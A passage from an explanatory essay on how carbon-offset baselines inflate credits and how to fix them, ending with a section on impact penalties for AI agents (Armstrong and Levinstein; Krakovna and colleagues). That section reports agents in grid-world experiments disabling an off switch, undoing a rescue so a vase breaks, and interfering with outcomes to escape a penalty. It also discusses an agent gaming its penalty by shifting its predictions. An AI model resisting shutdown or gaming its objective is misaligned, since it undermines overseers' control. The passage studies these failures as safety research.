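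The government averages could also underestimate what farms spend on energy. At GLD11336, a project covering nine farms, the developer's own figures imply electricity worth more than 16 million yuan a year, against a shortfall of 3.4 million. The government averages put those farms' energy spending at only 1.9 million yuan, less than the shortfall, so the method classed the project as additional. Either one of these figures is badly wrong or the treatment equipment uses most of the power. Several developers also wrote that gas would replace coal in provinces where the statistics show pig farms using no coal. Only 4 of 27 heat-only projects failed the test, compared with 14 of 22 that generated electricity, and at least part of that difference probably comes from the statistics.

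The paperwork is unreliable in simpler ways. A developer's cash-flow figures and sensitivity analysis should give the same shortfall, but the two differed by more than 15% at 63% of projects, according to *Offset project paperwork should be internally consistent. It's not* (Badgley and Chay, 2026). An auditor could have caught these discrepancies without a site visit.

A correct calculation showing that a digester would be profitable still wouldn't settle whether a farm would have built it without credits. Analyst Even Pay of the research firm Trivium China told Dialogue Earth that many breeders were losing money after an outbreak of African swine fever and might not have found the cash for a digester, however profitable it was over time. But farms receive credits only after the equipment is running, so the credits would have helped with the initial cost only if somebody was willing to lend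 against them.

Fred Gale, a former economist at the US Department of Agriculture, raised the opposite concern. Chinese farms had been building manure facilities for years under government pressure, and he doubted that a new farm could get approval without one. If he was right, some of the projects that passed the test weren't additional either. But a manure facility doesn't necessarily capture methane, so the regulations may explain only part of what the projects built.

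### Credits judged real, by type of project

In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects. They estimate that about 16% of the 972 million credits represented real reductions and the other 812 million did not. The last column of the table converts their percentages into over-crediting ratios.

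| Project type | Credits judged real | Over-crediting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power (China) | 0% | undefined |
| Forest management (US) | 0% | undefined |
| Cookstoves | 10.8% | 9.3 |
| SF6 destruction | 16.4% | 6.1 |
| Avoided deforestation | 24.7% | 4.0 |
| HFC-23 destruction | 68.3% | 1.5 |

The number of projects is less impressive than it looks, because 1,966 of them are wind farms, and the wind estimate uses only the 1,494 in China and comes from a single study. In that study, Chan and Huenteler found no significant evidence that CDM farms were less profitable than farms built without support. Probst and colleagues treat this result, and those of the two satellite studies of California's forest program, as meaning that 0% of the credits were real, but none of the three studies showed that. The Chinese comparison is also puzzling, because Calel and colleagues had looked for wind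 farms in China without CDM support and couldn't identify any. The two teams presumably used different data or definitions. Probst and colleagues left the Indian results out of their calculation because these give only a limit on the share of real credits, and that limit is well above zero.

The cookstove figure measures something different. Developers hand out stoves that burn less wood, and they calculate credits by multiplying several estimates, including how many households use the new stove, how much wood each saves, and what fraction of that wood would not have grown back. Saving wood that would have grown back earns no credits, because the regrowing trees reabsorb the carbon. Errors compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if a developer overstates each of three factors twofold, the project gets eight times too many credits.

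Almost all the cookstove evidence comes from Annelise Gill-Wiehl and co-workers, who used published research to recalculate these factors for 51 projects. They did not test whether people would have acquired the stoves anyway, so the 10.8% figure could be too high. In the remaining project, a randomized trial in India, 96 of 187 households received a stove. They didn't use significantly less wood than the other households, and 40% of them also kept using the old stove. Projects that metered fuel or stove use directly had the lowest risk of over-crediting, which suggests that better measurement could prevent much of it.

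These estimates can also change a lot when a few studies are added. A 2023 preprint by Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, *Systematic review of the actual emissions reductions of carbon offset projects*, had put the real share at 0.4% for cookstoves and 12% overall.

The 972 million credits are 19% of all credits issued by the main programs, and nobody evaluated that 19% project by project. For cookstoves and avoided deforestation, Probst and colleagues applied the average from the studied projects to every credit issued under the same methodologies. They found no suitable studies of credited projects in landfill gas, hydropower, solar power or industrial energy efficiency. Those projects could be better or worse than the ones in the table. Researchers may have first studied the types they already suspected, which would make 16% too low for the whole market. But hydropower and large solar plants,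 like wind farms, earn most of their money from electricity, so there is little reason to expect that credits decided whether developers built them.

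## New rules and checks for baselines, and how well they work

In most of the cases so far, the developer proposed the baseline and hired the auditor who approved it. Programs and researchers have since tried, mostly for forest credits, several ways to reduce the developer's influence.

### One forecast for a whole region

Verra manages baseline-setting itself under VM0048, which replaces its older forest methodologies. Outside data providers estimate how much forest a whole jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, will lose each year. They map where the clearing is most likely and assign each project a share of the expected loss. The baseline lasts six years instead of ten. ART TREES, a separate standard that lets whole countries or provinces earn credits, also derives its baseline from the jurisdiction's past clearing.

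Suppose a state loses 10,000 hectares of forest a year and contains five projects. Under the old rules, each developer could pick a different reference area and claim a baseline of 3,000 hectares, for a total of 15,000, more than the entire state was losing. Under VM0048, all five baselines must be shares of the same 10,000 hectares. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement, partly because the data providers have no direct financial stake in the number of credits.

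*VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the ratings firm Calyx Global, projects that under the new maps 15 established projects in Brazil could issue about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half could issue at least 50% fewer, some at least 90% fewer, and a few slightly more.

A 40% cut may not be enough. Swinfield and colleagues found a mean over-crediting ratio of 4.1, which would take a cut of about 76% to correct. After a 40% cut, a project with that ratio would still get about 2.5 times as many credits as it should. Brazilian projects may need a smaller correction, since Tang and colleagues found some of their best results there, and Calyx Global says the new maps agree closely with its own risk assessments. But Calyx's 40% figure is a preliminary projection of how many credits projects will receive, and it doesn't show whether the new baselines match the clearing that would have happened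 without the projects.

The new rule has also been slow to take effect. Calyx Global reported in April 2026, two and a half years after the rule's release, that Verra was about to issue the first credits under it. Verra had final maps for Peru and five Brazilian states. The 97 existing projects have to switch at their next verification once the map for their jurisdiction has been out for six months. Some developers applied early enough to avoid switching. Only three of five Peruvian projects seeking verification will use the new map, and probably none of four in Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia will. Some of these developers may have needed the money, but those with the most to lose under the new rule had the strongest reason to apply early.

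Developers also keep some influence over the calculation, because they still choose the figure for carbon stored per hectare and measure the clearing inside their own projects. Verra has a financial interest too. Its fees depend on the number of credits, as Giles and Coglianese point out in a reply to Verra reproduced in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*. According to Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines and tight liquidity provides further support*, Verra revised its draft maps for Pará and Mato Grosso after developers called the baselines overly conservative. The developers may have been right, but they can evidently still press for higher baselines.

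### Joining when clearing is about to fall

VM0048 and ART TREES still forecast clearing from a historical average. Swinfield and colleagues say the reference period is five or six years, while Calyx Global says VM0048 uses ten. The length matters a lot when clearing is falling.

Suppose a state's annual clearing drops steadily from 14,000 hectares to 5,000 over ten years. The average is 9,500 hectares for the full ten years and 7,000 for the last five. A project with a tenth of the state's risk would get a baseline of 950 hectares a year using the ten-year average, or 700 using the five-year average. If the trend continued, the project could expect to lose no more than 500 hectares a year. Its developer could therefore do nothing and still collect credits for at least 450 hectares a year with the ten-year average, or 200 with the five-year average.

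Calyx Global says Verra assumes that few jurisdictions currently have a clear downward trend in deforestation, and thinks Verra should revisit this assumption. One reason to do so is that tropical primary forest loss fell 36% year on year, according to a World Resources Institute report cited in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (Anil Madhavapeddy, 2026). A one-year fall doesn't establish a trend, but if the baseline is based on earlier years, part of such a fall could earn credits.

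Historical averages also miss increases in clearing, so they wouldn't bias the total if jurisdictions joined at random. Swinfield and colleagues note that clearing in jurisdictions without a program has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. A government that plans to crack down on illegal clearing can expect clearing to fall below the forecast. If governments tend to join just before clearing falls, ART TREES will over-credit them even though nobody has tampered with the data. This is another form of adverse selection, based on when governments join rather than which land is enrolled.

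Governments or landowners could also clear more forest before the program starts. Suppose the reference and crediting periods each last five years. If a government allows an extra 1,000 hectares of clearing in the reference period, the annual baseline rises by 200 hectares, and the government gains 1,000 hectares of credits over the crediting period. The people who cleared the forest also keep the timber and the land. A developer with 5% of the state's baseline would get only 50 of those 1,000 hectares of credits, so this tactic is much less attractive to developers in a large jurisdiction. Swinfield and colleagues raise both early clearing and well-timed enrolment as risks but don't measure how often either occurs.

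Verra approved its first government-led forest program in June 2026, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra approves first jurisdictional and nested REDD+ carbon programme* (2026). "Nested" means that individual projects can earn credits inside a jurisdiction that has its own baseline. Each project's share of that baseline comes from a risk map. West, Bomfim and Haya found that two permitted maps could give the same Brazilian project a baseline of 320 or 8,713 hectares. Developers can no longer choose between maps, but they can still enroll land where the official map is wrong in their favour.

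Calyx Global gives the example of a well-protected state reserve at the edge of a region where farmers are clearing forest. The maps are often based only on land cover, so they can show the reserve as highly threatened. Long-held private forest with secure ownership may have the same problem. The fixed total for the state doesn't prevent this, because owners can choose not to take part if the map understates the threat to their land.

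### Waiting to see what similar land loses

Swinfield and colleagues want programs to issue credits only against ex post baselines. Their preferred methods include PACT (Permanent Additional Carbon Tonne), one of the matching methods in their own synthesis. PACT matches squares of forest 30 metres wide and repeats the matching 100 times with different random samples of land outside the project, so the result doesn't depend on a single sample. The developer earns credits for the difference between what the matched land lost and what the project lost over the same years.

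An ex post baseline reflects changes that a forecast would miss. Madhavapeddy, who worked on the synthesis, gives fire as an example. Fire caused 42% of the world's tree-cover loss in 2025, more than double its share twenty years earlier. A developer who fitted a baseline to clearing between 2002 and 2012 couldn't have anticipated this.

Ex post crediting needn't delay payment, because developers already have to measure clearing inside their projects before they receive credits. But it makes the number of credits harder to predict, which could discourage investors. *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits* (Rau, Holland and colleagues, 2025) points out that forest projects often wait about five years for revenue and need money at the start. It suggests using forecasts for early funding and adjusting the credits as measurements come in. The UK's Woodland Carbon Code already lets landowners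 choose between credits based on a forecast and more valuable credits issued after verification.

Verra has adopted ex post baselines for some other kinds of forest project. VM0045, for managed forests, uses matched plots from national forest inventories and updates the baseline as surveyors remeasure them. In California, the Board used the same kind of survey to set a regional average. Matched plots that start with as much carbon as the project leave no gap to credit on the first day, and the baseline rises if neighbouring owners also start cutting less. In December, Verra (2025) announced 18,326 credits for a family forest program in central Appalachia, the first under VM0045 to carry the ICVCM's quality label.

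VM0047 covers tree planting, where matched land can show how much forest would have grown back by itself. In April 2026, Verra approved the first credits under it, 230,120 for a project in Brazil's Cerrado (Verra, 2026). These first batches are tiny compared with the 1.3 billion credits Verra had issued by mid-2025. They show that a large program can use ex post baselines, but the announcements include no test of the baselines' accuracy.

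Matching can still over-credit a project. One cause is adverse selection, in which owners enroll forest that they know is safe for reasons that satellite data don't reveal. The features that researchers do measure can also be poor proxies. Swinfield and colleagues represent the economic value of land by the travel time to healthcare in 2019, but a town with a clinic isn't necessarily where people sell timber or cattle. Most of the projects also began before 2019 and may have changed the local roads, which affect travel times.

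The other is spillover, when a project changes what happens on the land used for comparison. Suppose two similar forests would each lose 100 hectares without a project. A project reduces the loss in one to 60, but 20 hectares of the clearing move to the comparison forest, which loses 120. The developer appears to have saved 120 − 60 = 60 hectares. The two forests together lost only 20 hectares less than they would have, so the over-crediting ratio is 3. The displaced clearing raised the credited saving from 40 hectares to 60, when it should have lowered it to 20.

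The matching studies leave out land near the project, which helps if farmers move a few kilometres. But protecting one forest might also raise crop or timber prices and encourage clearing much farther away, and Swinfield and colleagues warn that leaving out nearby land may not be enough.

### Testing baselines where there is no project

To test a baseline method, researchers can pretend that a patch of forest with no offset project has one and see whether the method correctly finds no effect. Economists call this a placebo test, after the inactive pill in a drug trial.

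Rau and colleagues chose 27 such areas in the wet tropics of South America, Africa and Southeast Asia. They were similar in size and remoteness to real projects but had no REDD+ activities. The researchers gave each an imaginary start date of 2011 and tried to estimate its clearing over the next ten years with four methods:

- **Own past:** assume that the area will continue to lose forest at its 2001–2011 rate.
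- **Regional past:** use the 2001–2011 rate on land in the same countries and ecological regions with similar forest, slope, elevation and remoteness.
- **Time-shifted matching:** find land that in the 1990s looked as the placebo area did in the 2000s, and use what it lost in the 2000s as the forecast for the 2010s.
- **Ex post matching:** find land that looked like the placebo area in the 2000s, and measure what it lost in the 2010s.

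The first three are ex ante forecasts, which a program could make in 2011, while the fourth can only be made later. For both kinds of matching, the researchers required the same type of forest cover, then chose the closest land using a score that combines the other features and adjusts for how much each varies.

The table shows how well each method estimated the actual clearing. The error is the average distance from the true rate, in percentage points a year. (An area that loses a tenth of its forest in ten years loses about 1.05% a year.) A fit of 1 means every estimate was exactly right, and 0 means the method did no better than giving every area the overall average.

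| Method | Average error | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Own past | 0.904 | 0.13 |
| Regional past | 0.876 | 0.50 |
| Time-shifted matching | 0.772 | 0.51 |
| Ex post matching | 0.480 | 0.85 |

Ex post matching fit best mainly because the causes of deforestation changed between the two decades. The own-past method compares each area with itself at an earlier date, so a poor choice of comparison land can't explain its very low fit. The two matching methods use the same features but cover different periods, and measuring the right decade raised the fit from 0.51 to 0.85.

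An area's own past was a fairly good guide over short periods, explaining up to 70% of the variation for 2011–2012 alone, but it got steadily worse as the period lengthened. The regional method did badly over short periods and improved over longer ones, perhaps because pressures in the surrounding landscape take time to reach a remote forest. VM0048 also relies on regional clearing, so it isn't obvious that its change from ten-year to six-year baselines will make them more accurate.

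Ex post matching had the best fit, but it overestimated clearing by an average of 0.297 percentage points a year. On 100,000 hectares of forest, that would credit a nonexistent project with saving roughly 300 hectares in its first year. The bias is also larger than PACT's median estimate of 0.18% a year saved, from the 17-project comparison by Swinfield and colleagues. The two figures come from different places, and one is a mean while the other is a median, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't show that the projects saved nothing. But if the same bias affected the matching studies of real projects, those projects saved less than the studies found, and the over-crediting was worse.

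The three forecasts were too low on average, by 0.213 to 0.847 percentage points. Many first-generation projects started around 2011, and simple forecasts on land that researchers had picked would have under-credited projects over the following decade. Yet developers' baselines were usually far too high, which an unexpected worldwide drop in clearing probably doesn't explain. The result fits better with the evidence that developers used more threatened reference areas and favourable models, although 27 sites can't represent every region where projects operated.

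Several of the researchers have roles at Canopy PACT, a charity that develops the method that performed best. They published their code and data, so others can check the result. Rau and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded land with REDD+ projects but not other protected areas. Protection at some placebo sites could have reduced clearing there and made the matched land look too threatened, which might explain part of the bias.

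A placebo test can't detect adverse selection, because researchers choose the sites and don't have an owner's private knowledge. A method could pass the test perfectly and still over-credit the owners who decide to enroll. Rau and colleagues propose a public set of placebo areas, some for developing methods and others for testing them. They think the approach could also work for whole jurisdictions if researchers can find enough suitable jurisdictions without a program.

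### Crediting less than the best estimate

A program can also deliberately set the baseline below its best estimate, as the CDM did when it cut the default HFC-23 ratio to 1%. A fixed ratio or deduction doesn't depend on developers' judgment, whereas Verra told developers to choose cautious assumptions and let them decide what counted as cautious.

Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing fewer credits to allow for uncertainty, or buying from several projects. The two measures protect against different errors. If estimates for 25 projects are independently too high or too low, the errors largely cancel, and the average's typical error is about one-fifth that of a single estimate. But if every estimate is 0.3 percentage points too high, so is the average, and only issuing fewer credits will help.

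Applying the same deduction to every project can make selection worse. Suppose two projects each save 100 hectares, but one claims 100 and the other claims 1,000. After a 75% deduction, the honest developer gets credit for 25 hectares and may have to close, while the other still gets credit for 250. It would be better to set both baselines by the same independent method and then subtract the method's error in placebo tests. If matched land loses 0.8% a year and the project loses 0.4%, the apparent saving is 0.4 percentage points. Subtracting the bias that Rau and colleagues found leaves about 0.1 percentage points.

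Many projects couldn't survive a correction of that size. Calyx Global's *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* warns that even VM0048's lower baselines could cause some to fail. It also estimates that at least a third of forest projects weren't reducing deforestation. Closing those projects would lose no carbon savings. The harder cases are projects that do slow deforestation but have relied on excess credits to pay their staff.

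Swinfield and colleagues conclude that prices will have to rise. Madhavapeddy goes further, arguing that the financial pressure to inflate baselines would disappear if forest credits earned anything like the price of permanent carbon removal. He puts forest credits at roughly $5 to $15 a tonne, compared with about $500 a tonne when a company takes carbon dioxide out of the air.

Higher prices would let honest developers cover their costs, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to cheat, because each hectare added to the baseline would be worth more. HFC-23 credits earned far more than the incinerators cost, yet many operators still seem to have kept their waste ratios high. Higher prices would be safer once developers no longer controlled the baseline.

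### Auditors that the developer doesn't choose

An audit could in principle catch many of these problems, but Verra had asked who, other than the developer, would pay for it. One answer comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, though the trial was about factory pollution, not carbon offsets.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions every year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer that auditors often didn't take all the measurements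 they reported.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, they made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
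4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The reforms cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so better incentives, not just better auditors, must explain much of the improvement. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution at those plants had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

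This is strong evidence that the reforms worked as a package, but the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, repeat measurements do little good, because a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business. That is a problem for Verra's current approach, which scores auditors on accuracy and consistency but still lets developers choose them.

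Verra also argues that every carbon project is different, so the developer and auditor have to negotiate the price. The trial's flat fee suits similar factories better than it would suit forests, cookstoves and rice fields. But a program could assign the auditor and charge the developer a fee based on the project's size and complexity.

Assigning auditors independently and making surprise checks would probably help most with facts that someone can measure again. A second team can check satellite images for clearing or visit households to see whether they use their stoves. The cookstove developer C-Quest Capital disclosed alleged fraud by its former chief executive that had led to over-crediting, and Verra says the developer was at fault, not its auditors. Surprise visits are useful in such cases, when an auditor can't trust the developer's data.

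Engineers in Gujarat could take another sample from the same chimney, but nobody can measure what a forest would have lost without the project. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles said she had counted more than 100 judgments by auditors in a single audit. A program that rewarded auditors for agreeing on such questions might only encourage them to make the same mistakes. It could instead compare the baselines they approved with later losses on matched land, and give less work to auditors who repeatedly approved baselines that were too high.

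Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, argue that auditors can't guarantee the quality of credits under the present system. The auditors' trade association partly agrees, describing credit integrity as the program operator's responsibility. A properly independent auditor might well have questioned the Russian plant that reported burning more HFC-23 than it had generated. But the same auditor could have approved the Brazilian forest project's baseline with either risk map, because Verra's rules permitted both.

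## AI agents measured against the starting state or against doing nothing

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed judging an AI by how close it keeps the world to how it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. This counterfactual is no easier to observe than a forest's. They were worried that a very powerful AI could do great harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, such as shutting down the internet to filter spam. A list of forbidden outcomes would have to grow with the AI's power, so they looked for a general way to limit its impact.

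### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

In their proposal the AI maximizes

U = u − μR

This has the same form as Krakovna and colleagues' penalty formula, with u for the task reward, R for the AI's impact and μ in place of β. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u but not R, so the AI can't make up for a huge impact by doing its task extremely well.

To make the comparison precise, they imagine that the start signal travels through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means the signal gets through, and ¬X means it doesn't. The AI forecasts the world in both cases, and R measures how far the forecasts differ.

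Every action moves some atoms, so a comparison atom by atom would make everything count as a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for one possible combination of their values. Then

R = max |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

with the maximum taken over all combinations. Suppose, to simplify, that the only quantity is whether Shanghai share prices rise on a certain day. If the AI forecasts a 50% chance with itself off and 51% with itself on, R is 0.01. If its plan involves taking over the exchange and the second forecast is 95%, R is 0.45.

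Comparing forecasts instead of outcomes also deals with chaotic effects. An AI that makes breakfast for an undecided voter might swing a close election. But if it can't predict which way, the candidates have the same odds in both forecasts, and the election adds nothing to R.

If the signal failed, the AI's builders would probably try again. A careless forecast of the baseline world without the AI would therefore contain the same AI, started slightly later. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this problem and suggest ways to make the AI ignore such attempts.

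They also doubt that a designer could set μ safely. In the earlier vase and omelette example, any weight between 1 and 50 worked. But here a designer might lower μ a million times while the AI did nothing, and the next reduction might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe value, because even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or AI research.

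One proposed solution is to give the AI a false baseline on purpose. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help, because deflecting the asteroid would change too much. So one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another supplies the vertical one, and each measures its impact as if the other were off. If the other were off, the laser would miss anyway, so each AI can give the right coordinate while its measured impact stays low. Together, the two coordinates let the laser deflect the asteroid. This stops working if the AIs can see each other.

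Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, but Krakovna and colleagues turned the idea into penalties that a simple agent could compute in a small simulated world.

### Two baseline states

Let s₀ be the state of the world when the agent starts, and s_t the state after t steps. The baseline state at step t is s′_t, and the first two options for it are:

- **Starting-state baseline:** s′_t = s₀, however much time has passed.
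- **Inaction baseline:** s′_t is the state that t null actions in a row would have produced from s₀.

Suppose a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right at every step, starting from square 1. After three steps, the dish is on square 1 in the starting-state baseline and on square 4 in the inaction baseline. The baselines differ only because the belt moves by itself. In a world where nothing changes unless the agent acts, they are the same. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that if chance affects the world, the inaction baseline is a range of possible states, each with its own probability.

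An agent that does nothing is easier to simulate than a world without the agent, but the two can differ. A delivery robot that stands still for an hour may block a corridor that would have been clear without it.

### Measuring what the agent can no longer reach

The penalty also needs a deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues build theirs from reachability, which depends on how quickly the agent could get from one state to another:

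reach(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ

N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the agent follows the policy that gives the highest value. With γ at 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.99³, or about 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ at 1, the undiscounted case, reachability depends only on whether the agent can reach the state.

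The simpler measure is unreachability:

d = 1 − reach(s_t; s′_t)

If the agent has moved a chair and needs three steps to put everything back as it was in the baseline, d is about 0.03. If it has broken a vase, it can't return to the baseline, and d is 1.

However, the penalty cannot exceed 1, so breaking more vases adds nothing to it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this a "what the hell effect". Once a task has required one irreversible action, such as breaking an egg, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid others.

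Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues prefer, averages the loss of reachability over every state:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(s′_t; s) − reach(s_t; s), 0)

The sum covers all states s, and |S| is how many there are. Any gains count as zero.

A world with two vases that the agent can break but not repair has four states: both vases intact, only the first intact, only the second intact, and both broken. If both are intact in the baseline, all four states are reachable from it. Once the agent breaks the first vase, it can reach only two of them, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks the other as well, it can reach only one state, and d rises to 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases.

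In a world of many vases, relative reachability penalizes each broken vase less than the one before. Breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the first adds 0.5, the third 0.125 and the tenth less than 0.001. An agent that has already broken nine vases therefore has very little reason to spare the tenth. Relative reachability weakens the "what the hell effect" but doesn't remove it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people most want to keep reachable.

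### The sushi dish

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world representing a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant to test the starting-state baseline. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a diner eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there without touching the dish, or by stepping onto the dish's square and knocking the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

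With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent takes the dish off the belt. The dish exists in the starting state, and once the diner has eaten it, no state containing the dish can be reached. The penalty includes that loss even though the agent didn't cause it, so the agent can avoid the penalty by interfering to keep the food from the diner. Under the inaction baseline, the diner also eats the dish when the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by intervening.

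*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an incentive to interfere. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effect term remains. An agent with no task should do nothing, or follow whatever other default the designer has chosen. If some other behaviour scores higher, the side-effect term gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

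Their smallest example has two states. Food is on the table in the first, and by default the world moves permanently to the second, where somebody has eaten it. The agent can prevent the change. In this paper the agent earns a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, instead of paying a penalty. Without a baseline, preventing the change scores higher whenever

F₀ > (1 − γ)·F₁

where F₀ is the probability that the next task needs the first state and F₁ the probability that it needs the second. With γ at 0.99, interference pays unless tasks that need the eaten food are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the uneaten food.

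Krakovna and colleagues then change the bonus so that it ignores tasks that would have become impossible if the agent had done nothing. They prove that this removes the incentive in any world without chance events. They don't claim that the default is good. Bad things can happen while an agent does nothing, but these aren't side effects of its actions.

### The rescued vase

The inaction baseline fails in a second conveyor-belt world, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and should then stay put. With some deviation measures, it instead does what is called undoing: it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

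In the baseline, nobody rescues the vase, so it breaks. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the agent receives a penalty for it at every step until the episode ends.

Suppose the agent would need four steps to get from the rescued vase to the baseline state. Discounted unreachability is then 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.04, so with β at 10 the agent loses about 0.4 points a step. If it keeps the vase safe for the remaining 15 steps, it loses about 6 points and finishes with 44. If it puts the vase back, the deviation shrinks to zero over four steps, so it loses about 1 point and finishes with 49.

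Changing β doesn't help. A smaller β reduces both losses, but undoing the rescue still scores higher because the agent keeps the 50 points either way. If β is large enough, the agent won't rescue the vase at all.

### What the experiment found

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions on agents that used tabular Q-learning, a simple method in which the agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and updates it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began by acting at random, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and stopped doing so for the last 1,000. The researchers averaged results over 20 random seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers).

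They also gave each world a performance score, hidden from the agent, based on whether the agent completed the task safely. They rescaled it so that 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 was the failure that the world was designed to test for. For each penalty they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the highest average performance over the last 100 episodes.

The table shows what happened when they used each baseline in the world where it was expected to fail.

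| Deviation measure | Sushi world, starting-state baseline | Vase world, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Leaves the dish | Puts the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Leaves the dish | Keeps the vase safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Takes the dish | Puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Takes the dish | Keeps the vase safe |
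| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses and gains | Takes the dish | Puts the vase back |

Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline, and both discounted measures scored 0 in the vase world with the inaction baseline. When the researchers swapped the baselines, all the penalties did well in both worlds. Attainable utility, a related measure based on how well the agent could pursue other goals, mostly followed the same pattern as relative reachability. One version sometimes avoided undoing, probably because the agent hadn't finished learning.

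Unreachability passed the sushi test only because the agent can't restore that world's starting state, whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum of 1 and doesn't affect what happens to the dish.

In the vase world, an agent that has rescued a vase can still break it, but that takes a few steps. A discounted measure treats this delay as a small loss, which the agent can remove by breaking the vase. An undiscounted measure ignores the delay, so the rescue incurs no penalty for the agent to remove. But if the measure also counts gains, the rescue counts as a deviation, because the agent can now reach states with an intact vase that would be lost in the baseline.

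Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses therefore works with the inaction baseline in both worlds. It also passed a third test, in which the agent had to push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. The unreachability measure failed that test with every baseline, because any way of moving the box made the baseline state unreachable.

This combination ignores any mess that the agent could clean up, even if it never does. It also failed in a fourth world, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability that counted only losses, but not under those that also counted gains. Staying on probably gives the agent more options, which a measure that counts only losses does not penalize. The change that stops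 an agent from breaking the vase can therefore also remove a reason for it to accept being shut down.

These early, very small experiments give stronger evidence of the penalties' failures than of their successes. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the penalties caused the bad behaviour. The researchers chose β using the hidden score, so a score of 0 means that none of the eight values worked well. A score near 1 is less reassuring, because a designer who could measure true performance that well would hardly need a general penalty.

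The agents also used a perfect simulator to find out what each null action would do, so they never had to estimate the counterfactual baseline. In the 2020 experiments, the agents instead learned this from their own experience of doing nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they hadn't yet tried this. Krakovna and colleagues report results similar to those with an exact baseline, but the worlds were still tiny.

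In a realistic setting, an agent would have to predict both the baseline and its own effects. Naiff and Goel warn that it could then lower its penalty by changing its predictions instead of its behaviour. For example, an agent that started predicting that the vase would have survived anyway would no longer be penalised for saving it. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem.

### When an agent should undo its effects

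Undoing the effects of an action is sometimes desirable. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the inaction baseline, the door stays closed and the vase stays upright, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so it gives the agent no such reason once the door is open. This is why they recommended inaction from the start of the episode as the baseline, after favouring the stepwise version in their earlier paper.

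*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a blog post by Victoria Krakovna (Vika, 2020), adds a driving example. A car accelerates towards its destination and will hit a pedestrian at a red light unless it brakes. The inaction baseline rewards braking, which undoes the earlier acceleration, because the pedestrian would have been safe if the car had never moved.

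Krakovna distinguishes between effects that are part of the objective and effects that aren't. The agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but it should leave the vase intact, because that was the purpose of the rescue. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these cases, because in both the world differs from the baseline.

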